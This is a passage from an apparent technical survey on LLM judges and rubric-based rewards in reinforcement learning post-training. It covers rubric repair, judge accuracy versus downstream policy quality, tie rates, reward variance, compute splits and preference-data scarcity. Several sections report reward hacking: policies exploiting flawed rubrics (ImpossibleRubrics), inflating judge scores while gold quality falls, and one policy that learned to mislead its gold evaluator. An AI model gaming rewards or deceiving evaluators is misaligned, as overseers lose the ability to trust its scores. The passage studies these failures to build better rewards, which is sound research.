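The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three in a row without an accepted revision. On nine sets of paired answers, the repaired rubrics picked the better answer 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the original rubrics and 74.0% for the best competing method. The rubrics hardly grew, so the improvement came from better criteria. When the attacking model was asked only to describe possible defects, instead of writing flawed answers, accuracy fell to 71.7%.

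Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. The 7-billion-parameter policy's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 33.6% with the repaired rubrics, 30.2% with the original rubrics and 28.9% before training.

The evidence about reward hacking is indirect. The policies did well when the benchmarks controlled for length and style, two common ways to inflate a score, but the paper doesn't track a gold score over a long run. The repaired rubrics may be better at the start and still let the gold score peak and then decline. Mistakes by the model that confirms the defects can also end up in the repaired rubrics.

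Yu and colleagues' system limits the errors a judge makes when applying the rubric. When a criterion concerns a specific value, such as a time or a number, a language model only extracts that value from the answer, and a program compares it with the target. The model isn't given the target, so it can't credit the answer with a value the answer doesn't contain. An answer that fails any essential criterion gets no reward. In the sodium bicarbonate example, the answer with the wrong dose would rightly get no reward, but neither would the answer with the right dose, because it left out an essential formula.

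### A stress test for generated rubrics

*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a model can exploit rubrics written by other language models. Its 169 tasks call for a firm conclusion that the supplied evidence can't support, so an honest answer has to explain the problem. Each task has a hidden certificate that sets out which claims the evidence allows.

A model writes a rubric from the question and evidence, and Claude Opus 5 then writes an answer designed to score highly on it. The rubric fails if this answer breaks the certificate but still scores at least as high as an honest one. In one medical task, the rubric counted a lack of trials as proof that a treatment had no effect. An answer that repeated this mistake scored 100, while the honest answer scored 36.

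Across 150 tasks, the failure rate ranged from 8% for rubrics by Claude Opus 5 to 26% for those by GPT-5.4-mini. On 45 tasks selected for their difficulty, it ranged from 36% to 98%. Reference rubrics that followed the certificates never failed on those 45 tasks, so sound rubrics were possible, but someone had to work out in advance what an honest answer could claim.

Telling the rubric writers to reward faithful use of the evidence reduced the failures without eliminating them. Claude Opus 5's failure rate on the hard tasks fell from 36% to 22%, a drop that could be due to chance.

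The absolute rates are uncertain because they depend on which model checks answers against the certificates. When Qin and colleagues changed only this checker, keeping one set of 45 rubrics, answers and scores fixed, the failure rate was 33.3%, 75.6% or 66.7%. The attacking model reads the rubric, whereas a policy normally learns about it only through rewards but gets far more attempts. The benchmark therefore shows that a weakness exists, but not how soon a policy would find it during training.

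### Retraining the judge

To keep the judge familiar with the policy's changing answers, a developer can label new ones and retrain the judge before continuing. Gao and colleagues estimated the benefit by extending their formula for reinforcement learning. If k judges in turn each cover an equal share of the distance d, the gain becomes

R = d(a − b × ln d + b × ln k).

With a = 1 and b = 0.5, one judge gives a peak gain of 1.36 at d = 2.72. Four judges give a peak gain of 5.44 at d = 10.9, both exactly four times as large. In effect, the formula adds up the peak gains of four judges used one after another, with each replaced when its gain peaks.

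This is a derivation that Gao and colleagues didn't test experimentally. It assumes that each new judge is as reliable on the latest answers as the first was on the original ones, and that the distances can be added together. Later answers may be harder to label because their faults are subtler, as DeepSeek found with mathematical proofs. Retraining also doesn't remove the ordinary random errors that make scores too optimistic from the start, and it can't correct a blind spot that the labellers share with the judge.

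### Delay or removal

The evidence suggests that existing methods can delay over-optimisation and reduce its damage, but not that they can eliminate it. In the 2022 formulas, over-optimisation disappears only if b reaches zero, which no judge in those experiments achieved. Retraining should move the peak further away, a KL limit stops the policy before the peak, and Rubric Dropout makes the later decline shallower without moving the peak much.

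A stronger judge came closest to removing the problem, since its scores tracked the panel's throughout training. But the panel still preferred the original model to the trained one when it judged without the rubrics. A developer therefore needs a measure of quality that uses neither the training judge nor the training criteria, and needs to check it throughout the run.

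## Whether an accurate judge is a good source of reward

Developers usually compare judges by their accuracy on a fixed set of labelled answers, but a judge's value in training depends on the quality of the policy trained with it. The two can differ because training applies the judge to the policy's own answers, which change with every update, and because most methods use the sizes of the scores as well as their order. Several experiments have found cases where a more accurate judge led to a worse policy.

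### More accurate judges, weaker policies

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, tested judges of creative writing using pairs of stories that Reddit users had written for the same prompt. They counted the story with more votes as the better one. A Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters learned from 21,000 of these pairs and then agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 others. The team used this model as the gold evaluator to label about 21,800 more pairs, then trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to reproduce its labels.

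The team built two judges at each size. The answer-only judge outputs only A or B and was trained with supervised fine-tuning. The reasoning judge writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and was trained with GRPO, with a reward for each correct verdict.

The team then used the judges to train policies with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters by online direct preference optimisation (DPO). In this method, the policy writes two stories for a prompt, the judge picks one, and the update makes that story more likely relative to the other. The gold evaluator compared stories from different stages of training, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings, as used in chess. A policy 100 points ahead of another should win about 64% of comparisons.

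At every size, the reasoning judge matched the gold evaluator's labels more often than the answer-only judge did. But the answer-only judges produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight matched settings:

| Policy size | Judge size | Lead of the answer-only judge's policy, in Elo points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 4 billion | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7 billion | 4 billion | +113 | 43 to 176 |
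| 4 billion | 0.6 billion | +41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4 billion | 1.7 billion | +145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4 billion | 4 billion | +135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4 billion | 8 billion | +41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4 billion | 14 billion | +269 | 128 to 488 |
| 8 billion | 4 billion | +302 | 158 to 573 |

The average lead of 126 points corresponds to winning about 67% of comparisons. The intervals reflect only the uncertainty from the choice of comparisons. Each setting had one training run, so the intervals don't show how much a second run would differ.

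Policies trained with reasoning judges also fell further from their peak, by an average of 130 points compared with 60 for the others. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, the reasoning judge's rating of the policy rose from 1,808 to 1,972 between updates 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

The same mismatch appeared between versions of a single judge. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from update 250 trained a better policy than the one from update 300, even though it was less accurate (79.2% versus 82.3%). Both versions reasoned before answering, so a difference in format can't explain this result.

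Judge size predicted the trained policy's rating better than judge accuracy did. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and answer-only judges, the average of the policy's five highest ratings was 1,467 for a 4-billion-parameter judge, 1,513 for 8 billion and 1,630 for 14 billion. Ratings thus kept rising even when the judge was more than three times the size of the policy. The pattern was less regular with reasoning judges, where the 8-billion-parameter judge produced a slightly better policy than the 14-billion-parameter one.

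### Doubts about the gold evaluator

These rankings depend on a gold evaluator that gives answer-only verdicts and, like all the judges and policies, is a Qwen3 model. The answer-only judges may share some of its preferences in ways that a test on human-written stories doesn't reveal. As a check, the team had a much larger Qwen3 model compare the best outputs from two of the settings. It chose the policy trained with the answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference.

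Highly rated writing could also be repetitive. With a 4-billion-parameter policy and judge, 94% of the stories from the best answer-only policy opened with the same line. A judge that is given one prompt at a time can't penalise repetition across prompts.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found the opposite ranking on general instructions. Their gold evaluator was GPT-OSS-120B, and their judges were Qwen3 models that scored answers from 0 to 9. Answer-only judges of every size led to severe reward hacking, while policies trained with reasoning judges kept earning higher gold scores. But the team read the outputs and found that the policy had learned to mislead the gold evaluator, so its high gold scores did not prove it was a good policy. The same policy won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on the Arena-Hard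 benchmark, where GPT-4.1 was the judge.

Agreement with the gold evaluator, on a scale where 100 is perfect, didn't predict which judges would produce high gold scores:

| Judge | Agreement before policy training | Policy's gold score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, reasoning, trained by reinforcement learning alone | 85.1 | low |
| 4 billion, reasoning, first fine-tuned on the gold evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | high |
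| 14 billion, answer-only | 87.8 | low |
| 8 billion, reasoning, first fine-tuned on the gold evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | high |
| 14 billion, answer-only, with the gold evaluator's rubrics | 89.7 | low |

The top row may help reconcile the two studies. The reasoning judges in the creative-writing study also learned through reinforcement learning alone, without examples of the gold evaluator's reasoning. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, judges trained this way failed much as answer-only judges did. Judges that learned to copy the evaluator's reasoning avoided this failure, but they may also pick up the evaluator's weaknesses.

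### Ties within a group

Ranking accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a judge spreads its scores. A group of rollouts with identical rewards gives GRPO no learning signal, and a judge can produce such a group by giving the same score to rollouts that differ in quality. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often rewards are identical using a tie rate and a uniformity rate. The tie rate is the share of pairs within a group that have identical rewards, averaged over groups. The uniformity rate is the share of groups in which every reward is the same.

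Suppose a judge scores eight rollouts, giving six of them 0.8, one 0.6 and one 0. The six equal scores form 15 of the group's 28 pairs, so the tie rate is 54%. The group still provides a training signal for GRPO because the scores aren't all equal. The advantages are +0.47 for each rollout scored 0.8, −0.28 for the one scored 0.6 and −2.56 for the one scored 0. The update mostly discourages the worst rollout and reinforces the top six equally, even if one of them is much better than the rest.

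One way to reduce ties is to have the judge rate each criterion of a rubric from 0 to 10 instead of marking it true or false. Zhang and colleagues tried this with two small policies and two judges, in medicine and science. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight training settings, and the resulting policies scored higher in 10 of 16 comparisons. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, the policies trained on ratings scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, although that judge's measured accuracy was lower with ratings in every setting. The accuracy comparison is only approximate, because a rating earned partial credit for being close to the reference while a true/false verdict didn't. The improvements in the policies' scores were small, about 0.03 or less on a scale from 0 to 1.

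Marking all the criteria in one call saves computation but can increase ties. When the 3-billion-parameter judge did this for one policy in science, the share of uniform groups rose from 2.6% to 33.8%, and the policy's score on the science test fell from 0.516 to 0.494. With GPT-OSS-20B as the judge, the share rose only from 4.3% to 7.6%, and the policy's score barely changed.

A low tie rate isn't a reliable guide by itself either. In one medical setting, GPT-OSS-20B tied 69.4% of pairs when it gave verdicts without critiques and 34.8% when it wrote a critique first, yet the policies trained on those verdicts scored 0.262 and 0.261 on HealthBench. Giving the verdict before the critique produced the best policy in 12 of 16 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge's mistaken critique can lead it to the wrong verdict.

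### Small differences between scores

Scores that differ only slightly can also slow learning. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, define reward variance as the average squared distance between a rollout's reward and the policy's mean reward on that prompt. Suppose four rollouts run from worst to best:

| | Scores, from worst rollout to best | Pairs in the right order | Reward variance |
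|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 0.50, 0.51, 0.52, 0.53 | 6 of 6 | 0.000125 |
| Judge B | 0.2, 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 5 of 6 | 0.05 |

Suppose judge A ranks answers perfectly, but judge B's rewards have 400 times the variance. Razin and colleagues prove that the training time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the variance raised to the power −1/3. If everything else is equal, this bound is about 7.4 times as high with judge A. They also prove that training with a perfectly accurate judge can be arbitrarily slower than training with a very inaccurate one.

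The experiments trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and used a preference judge, ArmoRM, as the true reward. One training judge kept ArmoRM's exact ranking but squeezed the scores together, giving a variance of 0.11. Five ordinary judges had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own answers correctly. Training on the judge with the perfect ranking raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate judges. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on one ordinary judge even worked better than training directly on the true reward.

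Accuracy became more important as training continued. With the ordinary judges, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall because of reward hacking. The average of variance and accuracy had a 0.94 correlation with the early gain in true reward, compared with 0.83 for variance alone, though these figures come from only a handful of judges.

This experiment used RLOO, which compares each reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, so judges A and B would both produce advantages of about ±1.34 and ±0.45. Low variance is therefore less of a problem under GRPO, as long as the small differences aren't just noise.

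The variance of a judge's scores also depends on the policy. A judge may give clearly different scores to poor answers but nearly equal scores to everything a stronger policy writes. When Razin and colleagues tried four public judges on several policies, the best judge differed from one policy to another, so no single leaderboard can rank judges for every training run.

### Mistakes that do no harm

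Some of a judge's mistakes matter much more than others. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that a wrong score has little effect if the policy almost never writes the answer being scored. A wrong score is also usually harmless if it is below the policy's average reward, unless the answer is among the best.

Other mistakes can speed up learning. Suppose a policy writes a poor answer worth 0 on 69% of attempts, a mediocre one worth 0.5 on 30% and an excellent one worth 1 on 1%. The average reward is 0.16. In the simplest case that Shang and colleagues analyse, the push towards an answer is its probability times its reward above the average:

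- for the mediocre answer, 0.30 × (0.5 − 0.16) = 0.102;
- for the excellent answer, 0.01 × (1 − 0.16) = 0.0084.

The accurate rewards push the policy towards the mediocre answer about 12 times as strongly as towards the excellent one, and training can stall at the mediocre answer. If a judge wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of 0, the average reward falls to 0.01. The push towards the excellent answer becomes 0.0099, and the push towards the mediocre answer becomes slightly negative.

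For the same reason, partial credit can slow training when partly right answers are much more common than fully right ones. Shang and colleagues also designed accuracy measures that weight each mistake by its likely harm. These usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

### Where accuracy carries over

A judge's accuracy can predict training results well when it measures the size of the judge's errors and not only how the judge ranks attempts. *RoboReward* (2026) measured accuracy as the average distance between predicted and true rewards, and found a strong positive correlation between accuracy and the robot policy's performance in simulated tasks. To keep that distance small, a judge has to reproduce the real differences between attempts, which a ranking test doesn't require.

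A judge's probabilities can also stay accurate while the policy changes. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy against a judge designed so that about 70% of the answers it rates at 0.7 are right. Across 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the judge's probabilities missed the true rate by an average of 7.4 percentage points, compared with 14.1 for a conventional judge built on the same model. The calibrated judge's average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy, so there was no sign of reward hacking. The policy still gained only part of the expected improvement, because both judges gave almost no usable signal in some groups.

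### A small probe against a larger judge

A judge can give graded scores without writing anything. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a probe, a simple classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. The model processes the question, the answer and one criterion, and the probe estimates the probability that the answer meets the criterion. They trained only the probe, and for the reinforcement learning runs they fitted it to GPT-4o's labels on 500 responses, which cost about $2.43.

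They then trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions with different judges, and GPT-4o scored the results:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o on fixed answers | Policy's final score |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | – | 0.232 |
| 0.6-billion-parameter probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7-billion-parameter probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4-billion-parameter probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8-billion-parameter probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
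| 8-billion-parameter generative judge | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The 1.7-billion-parameter probe produced the best policy of any probe, although two larger probes were more accurate. After 800 updates, Xie and colleagues examined eight groups of rollouts for three of the judges. The 8-billion-parameter probe scored every rollout above 0.95, and the standard deviation within a group averaged 0.0005, compared with 0.032 for the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. Differences that small give GRPO little to learn from. But the near-perfect scores could also result from reward hacking, since one of the resulting policy's answers contained repeated stray formatting and got 0 from GPT-4o.

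The lead of the policy trained with the small probe is less certain over the generative judge's policy than over the untrained one. Each judge had one training run and the final test had only 100 questions, so the confidence intervals for 0.643 and 0.594 overlap widely. The probe had also learned from GPT-4o's labels, which gave it an advantage when GPT-4o scored the policies. A blind human check of 100 comparisons supports the improvement over the untrained policy, with 72 preferences for the trained policy and 6 for the untrained one, but it didn't include the generative judge's policy.

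The probe more clearly saved computation, using 2.33 hours of judging time compared with 24.98 for the generative judge. The whole run was only about a fifth shorter, at 8 hours 52 minutes instead of 11 hours 12 minutes, because judging calls ran in parallel and the policy still had to generate answers and be trained on them.

### Dividing compute between policy and judge

Running a reasoning judge can take as much compute as running the policy. Suppose an 8-billion-parameter policy writes a 1,000-token answer and trains on it. This takes 64 trillion operations, at two per parameter for each token read or written and six for each token trained on. If a judge of the same size reads the answer and writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning, it adds about 32 trillion. Judging seven criteria in separate calls would add about 224 trillion, unless the judge can reuse its reading of the answer.

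Liu and colleagues ran their reasoning judges on four machines with eight GPUs each, as many as they used to train the policy. Shortening the judges' reasoning saved compute but produced policies that scored lower with the gold evaluator. Comparing rollouts in pairs instead of scoring them one at a time made training take about six times as long.

When the compute budget is fixed, a judge that uses more compute leaves less for everything else. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divided the compute for maths training into generating rollouts, updating the policy and running the judge. For a 3-billion-parameter policy with rule-based rewards, training reward was highest when updates took about 72% of the compute. With a 7-billion-parameter step-level judge, the best share was about 44%. The share fell because the judge took up part of the budget, not because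 the policy needed less training.

The judge brought almost no benefit on these problems, which a program could already score. The best policy trained with it solved 71.4% of 500 test problems, compared with 70.8% for simple answer checking, a difference of three problems. The best split also depended on the measure of success. The setting with the most updates usually had the highest final-answer accuracy, but a separate judge of the reasoning rated settings with fewer updates higher. Wilhelm and Kao therefore don't propose a general rule.

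In creative writing, a larger policy and a larger judge both helped. When the two shared 12 billion parameters and the judge was answer-only, an 8-billion-parameter policy with a 4-billion-parameter judge reached an average top rating of 1,645, compared with 1,513 for the reverse. With reasoning judges, the larger judge was the better choice, at 1,488 compared with 1,402. These pairs have the same total number of parameters but use different amounts of compute. A larger policy also needs more compute every time someone uses it, whereas a larger judge needs more only during training.

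## How much data judges learn from, compared with pre-training

A developer with more compute can train a larger judge, but the judge also needs examples of good and bad answers to learn from. These are a thousand times scarcer than pre-training data by one measure and millions of times scarcer by others.

### Tokens, comparisons and bits

The Skywork judge that scored 84.1% on RewardBench 2 learned from an unusually large dataset of 26 million comparisons (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025, *Skywork-Reward-V2*). If each comparison pairs two 500-token answers, the dataset has about 26 billion tokens. Microsoft AI pre-trained its base model on 30 trillion tokens, over 1,000 times as many.

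| Unit | Pre-training of Microsoft AI's base model | Skywork-Reward-V2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens read | 30 trillion | about 26 billion | about 1,150 |
| Labels | 30 trillion | 26 million | about 1.15 million |
| Bits in the labels, at most | about 530 trillion | 26 million | about 20 million |

The ratio of pre-training data to judge training data is much larger when counted in labels than in tokens, because every pre-training token is also a label, while a comparison provides only one label per 1,000 tokens.

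A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so a comparison holds at most one bit. Microsoft AI's model picks each token from a vocabulary of 200,019 tokens. Identifying one of that many equally likely options takes log₂ 200,019, or 17.6 bits.

Both totals in the last row are upper limits. Text is fairly predictable, and a token the model predicted with a probability of 25% carries only 2 bits. At that rate, pre-training would supply 60 trillion bits, or 2.3 million times as many as the comparisons.

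Disagreement between people also reduces the information in a comparison. If a label matches the majority's preference only 75% of the time, it carries roughly 0.19 bits of information about that preference. At that rate, 26 million labels would hold about 5 million bits, or less than a megabyte.

The comparison with pre-training depends as much on which judge is chosen as on which unit is used. DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness judge was trained on 66,000 comparisons. If each comparison is 1,000 tokens long, that is 66 million tokens, about 1/224,000 of the number used to pre-train the model.

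### From thousands of comparisons to millions

For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four answers contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the dataset held between about 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons. These are less informative than the same number of comparisons collected separately, because some follow from others. For example, if a contractor ranks A above B and B above C, then A is already ranked above C.

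The largest collections have since grown to tens of millions of comparisons by using free labels, such as the votes on public forums used in *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025). But some recent judges still learn from very little data. *CDRRM* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used 3,000 examples to train a model to write rubrics and another 3,000 to train a judge to apply them.

| Year | Dataset or judge | Size | Who or what chose the better answer |
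|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | InstructGPT | 33,000 prompts with ranked answers | contractors |
| 2023 | UltraFeedback | about 100,000 comparisons | a language model |
| 2024 | HelpSteer2 | about 7,000 comparisons | trained annotators |
| 2024 | RLHFlow | about 800,000 comparisons | various, from pooled public datasets |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1's helpfulness judge | 66,000 comparisons | a language model |
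| 2025 | WorldPM | about 15 million comparisons | forum users' votes |
| 2025 | Skywork-Reward-V2 | 26 million comparisons | people for a small part, models for the rest |
| 2026 | CDRRM | 6,000 examples | existing labels, with rubrics and explanations from a language model |

### Why labels stay scarce

The handbook *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a rule of thumb of $2–5 per human comparison. At that price, 26 million comparisons would cost $52–130 million. Matching the 30 trillion tokens of pre-training would take 30 billion comparisons of 1,000 tokens each and cost $60–150 billion.

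**Disagreement.** The handbook recommends asking three annotators about each pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. Three people can agree completely or split two to one, which is 67%, so this rule keeps only unanimous pairs. If each annotator independently picks the majority's choice 75% of the time, all three agree on 44% of pairs, and the developer pays for about seven labels per pair kept. The labels on those pairs match the majority's choice 96% of the time, up from 75% for a single annotator, but the rule also removes the pairs on which people's tastes differ most.

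A preference comparison becomes less useful for training a judge as the policy's answers change, while a book stays useful for pre-training from one model to the next. Microsoft AI therefore has annotators rate rollouts from its training runs, and tests its preference judge on those as well as on held-out comparisons.

Repeating the same labels helps only sometimes, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that a single pass worked best for its 72-billion-parameter judge.

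### What one score can carry

The policy also gets little information when it learns from a judge's scores. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) points out that a rollout may contain thousands of tokens, but the policy wrote them itself, so all the useful information is in the reward. A group of k rollouts therefore provides at most k × H bits of useful information, where H is the average information in one reward.

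For a pass/fail reward, H depends on how often the policy succeeds:

| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per group of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 |
| 25% | 0.81 | 6.5 |
| 1% | 0.08 | 0.65 |

Supervised fine-tuning provides far more bits of information than a reward does, because the model learns to reproduce every token of an example answer. But most of those bits describe wording and other incidental details, and nothing marks the ones that matter, whereas a reward directly reflects whether the answer succeeded.

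A rubric can carry more information than a pass/fail score. The sodium bicarbonate rubric has seven criteria, so its marks can hold up to 7 bits. Adding up the weights loses some of this. The seven marks can form 128 patterns but only 34 different totals, so the final reward holds at most 5.1 bits. For example, a rollout that misses one essential criterion (1.0) gets the same total as one that misses an important criterion and an optional one (0.7 + 0.3).

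The marks reach 7 bits only if the criteria are independent and each is met half the time, but in practice the criteria overlap. Liu, Yan and colleagues took an existing dataset in which most examples had at least seven criteria, deleted a few criteria at random and retrained the judge. Its accuracy stayed within 0.42 percentage points of 95.65%, so the deleted criteria had evidently added little beyond what the others covered. More bits also don't help if the judge marks the criteria wrongly.

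A comparison can carry more information if it also records how strongly people prefer one answer. *ResponseRank* (2025) used agreement between annotators as a sign of how strong a preference was. Its judge needed about 30% fewer comparisons to match the RewardBench 2 score of an ordinary Bradley–Terry judge.

### Quantity and quality of comparisons

Liu, Zeng and colleagues measured their judge's performance as its dataset grew to test whether more data helps. They had collected 40 million comparisons from more than 40 public sources, many labeled by language models, and then cleaned them in two stages.

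In the first stage, people carefully labelled a sample of pairs, and the team tested the current judge on it. For each pair in the sample, a program searched the collection for similar pairs. It fetched eight if the judge had picked the wrong answer, and fewer the more confident the judge had been in the right one, down to one at 90% confidence. Language models labelled the fetched pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples, and the team trained the judge on these newly labelled pairs. After eight rounds, this stage had covered about a million pairs.

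The second stage involved no people. It kept pairs whose existing labels matched the predictions of trained judges, and used language models to decide many of the others. This kept the cost down, but a label that a judge can already predict adds little information. If the judge gave the correct label a 95% probability, confirming that label adds only 0.07 bits.

In an early version of the collection, adding 12 million uncleaned comparisons to the training data produced a judge no better than the one the team had started with. With cleaned data, the judge kept improving as the dataset grew. An 8-billion-parameter judge trained on about 290,000 cleaned comparisons, 1.8% of that early version, beat the best earlier open judge, which had 70 billion parameters.

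The team reversed the labels on some of the rejected comparisons and added them to the 26 million, which raised the final judge's average score on seven benchmarks from 85.8% to 88.6%.

In a separate test of the first round, the team measured how much the effort put into each human label matters. The starting judge averaged 71.0%.

| What the annotators had | Judge's average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4% |
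| Also a description of the task and guidance on what to look for | 72.1% |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2% |

The most careful labels helped eight times as much as the quickest ones, but they take longer to produce. All these results come from testing the judge on benchmarks, and the creative-writing experiments showed that a more accurate judge doesn't always train a better policy.

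More prompts for the policy can't make up for a weak judge. When Shen and colleagues added 5 million prompts to their original 1 million, the policy's test scores didn't improve.

### What 15 million forum votes taught a judge

Wang, Lin and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen Team asked in May 2025 whether judges improve with data as predictably as language models do. They paired forum answers to the same question and treated the one with more net user votes as better. They first trained three 7-billion-parameter judges, each on 800,000 pairs from a different site. StackExchange, where people answer technical and other specialist questions, produced a better judge than Reddit or Quora did. Training on its mathematics board alone worked almost as well as training on the whole site, even on tests of general preference.

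The team then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million StackExchange pairs, in a single pass. The effect of more data depended on what the test measured:

- **Adversarial tests** contain well-written answers with planted errors, missing parts or irrelevant content. The loss fell steadily at every model size.
- **Objective tests** have known right answers, in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The 72-billion-parameter judge improved on all of them. The 7-billion-parameter judge improved on some and got worse on others, and the smallest judge didn't improve on any.
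- **Subjective tests** record which answer people or a language model preferred. The loss soon stopped falling at every size, and sometimes rose.

One explanation for the subjective results is answer length. Early in training, the judge was right on 82% of pairs where the better answer was longer but on only 57% where it was shorter. More data slowly raised accuracy on the second group without lowering it on the first, so the judge relied less on length. This improves its judgments on StackExchange but lowers its score on a test whose annotators like long answers.

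Correcting the tests for length and formatting partly supports this explanation. After the correction, the 72-billion-parameter judge did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on most of the subjective tests, so the bias had hidden a benefit of size. More data still didn't help. Wang and colleagues suspect that forum voters and the tests' annotators also differ in other ways.

When the judges selected answers for a policy, the best amount of data depended on the benchmark. With the 72-billion-parameter judge, AlpacaEval results were best after 600,000 pairs, while Arena-Hard results kept improving until about 10 million. Arena-Hard's instructions call for concise answers, which suits a judge that no longer favours longer answers.

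Training on forum votes also reduced the need for other labels. The team fine-tuned 72-billion-parameter judges, with and without the forum training, on ordinary preference datasets and tested them on choosing correct maths answers. Forum training raised accuracy from 69.9% to 77.2% for judges fine-tuned on the 7,000 comparisons in HelpSteer2. The gain was smaller, from 79.4% to 83.0%, for judges fine-tuned on the 800,000 comparisons in RLHFlow.

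### The square-root-log law

These experiments measure the judge, but developers want to know how much the policy can improve. In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on that improvement. In their model, the quality of each possible answer is drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the answers is relevant to a given prompt. The policy can use the labels to choose an answer, and its gain is the expected quality of that answer minus the average.

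M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt. The labels reveal nothing about any other answer, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The policy can therefore do no better than to find the best of the 2pM answers it has information about. For any positive number t, a standard inequality limits the expected gain from doing so:

gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM) / t + tσ² / 2

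The right-hand side is smallest when t = √(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) / σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

A limit on KL divergence restricts the gain in a similar way. If the policy can move only K nats from its starting point, the same kind of argument gives a maximum gain of σ√(2K). Both limits apply at once, so the smaller one decides:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

The table takes p = 1, which makes every comparison relevant to every prompt, and leaves K large enough not to matter:

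| Comparisons | ln(1 + 2M) | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 8.7 | 4.2 |
| 300,000 | 13.3 | 5.2 |
| 30 million | 17.9 | 6.0 |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 300,000 to 30 million multiplies the labelling cost by 100 but raises the limit by only 16%. If the policy can move only 10 nats, the extra comparisons don't raise the limit, which stays at about 4.5. To benefit from them, the developer would also have to let the policy move about 4.6 nats further.

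Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can get fairly close to this limit. With 300,000 comparisons, for example, a developer could rank 774 answers by comparing every pair. For large M, the gain from this approach is within a factor of about √2 of the limit. Random errors in the labels don't change the form of the law, although more comparisons may be needed to see it.

The experiment used a 70-billion-parameter judge as a simulated annotator to label up to 300,000 pairs of answers, 300 for each of 1,000 prompts. The team trained judges of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these labels. Each trained judge then chose among up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts, and the simulated annotator scored the choices.

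A curve of the form a + b√(ln M) accounted for 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain. With the smallest judge and clean labels, it accounted for 99.2%, compared with 80.3% for a curve in √M and 57.1% for a straight line in M. This is strong evidence that the best gain grows slowly with M, but it doesn't settle the exact formula. A curve in ln M accounted for 99.0% in the same test, and it fitted slightly better than √(ln M) when the smallest judge learned from noisy labels. For the larger judges, √(ln M) had a clearer advantage.

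The results may not carry over to real training runs. The annotator was a model with consistent preferences, and even the noisy labels followed a simple formula. The team only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already written, and didn't train any policies. They also increased M by adding prompts, so the effect of more comparisons is mixed with the effect of more varied ones. Because a and b are free parameters, a good fit supports the shape of the curve but not the limits in the table.

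The assumption that answers are independent departs furthest from practice. It implies that learning one answer is bad gives no information about similar answers. A real judge generalises because it starts as a language model that can recognise the same mistake in different words. The limit on M therefore applies only to information from the labels, and a judge with extensive prior knowledge could exceed it.

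### Making more data without more people

**Labels from models.** *The Hitchhiker's Guide* estimates that labels from a language model cost about a tenth as much as human labels and agree with them 85–90% of the time. But they may add little. When Liu, Zeng and colleagues used only language models to clean the data in the first round, the judge's score rose by 0.1 points, compared with 2.3 points for human cleaning. Showing the models similar examples with human labels added another 0.9 points at almost no extra cost, so a small amount of careful human work can improve many more automatic labels.

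**Synthetic comparisons.** Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, create new comparisons without writing any text. A language model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. Their method has three steps:

1. A small network with about 500,000 parameters learns to compress the embeddings and restore them.
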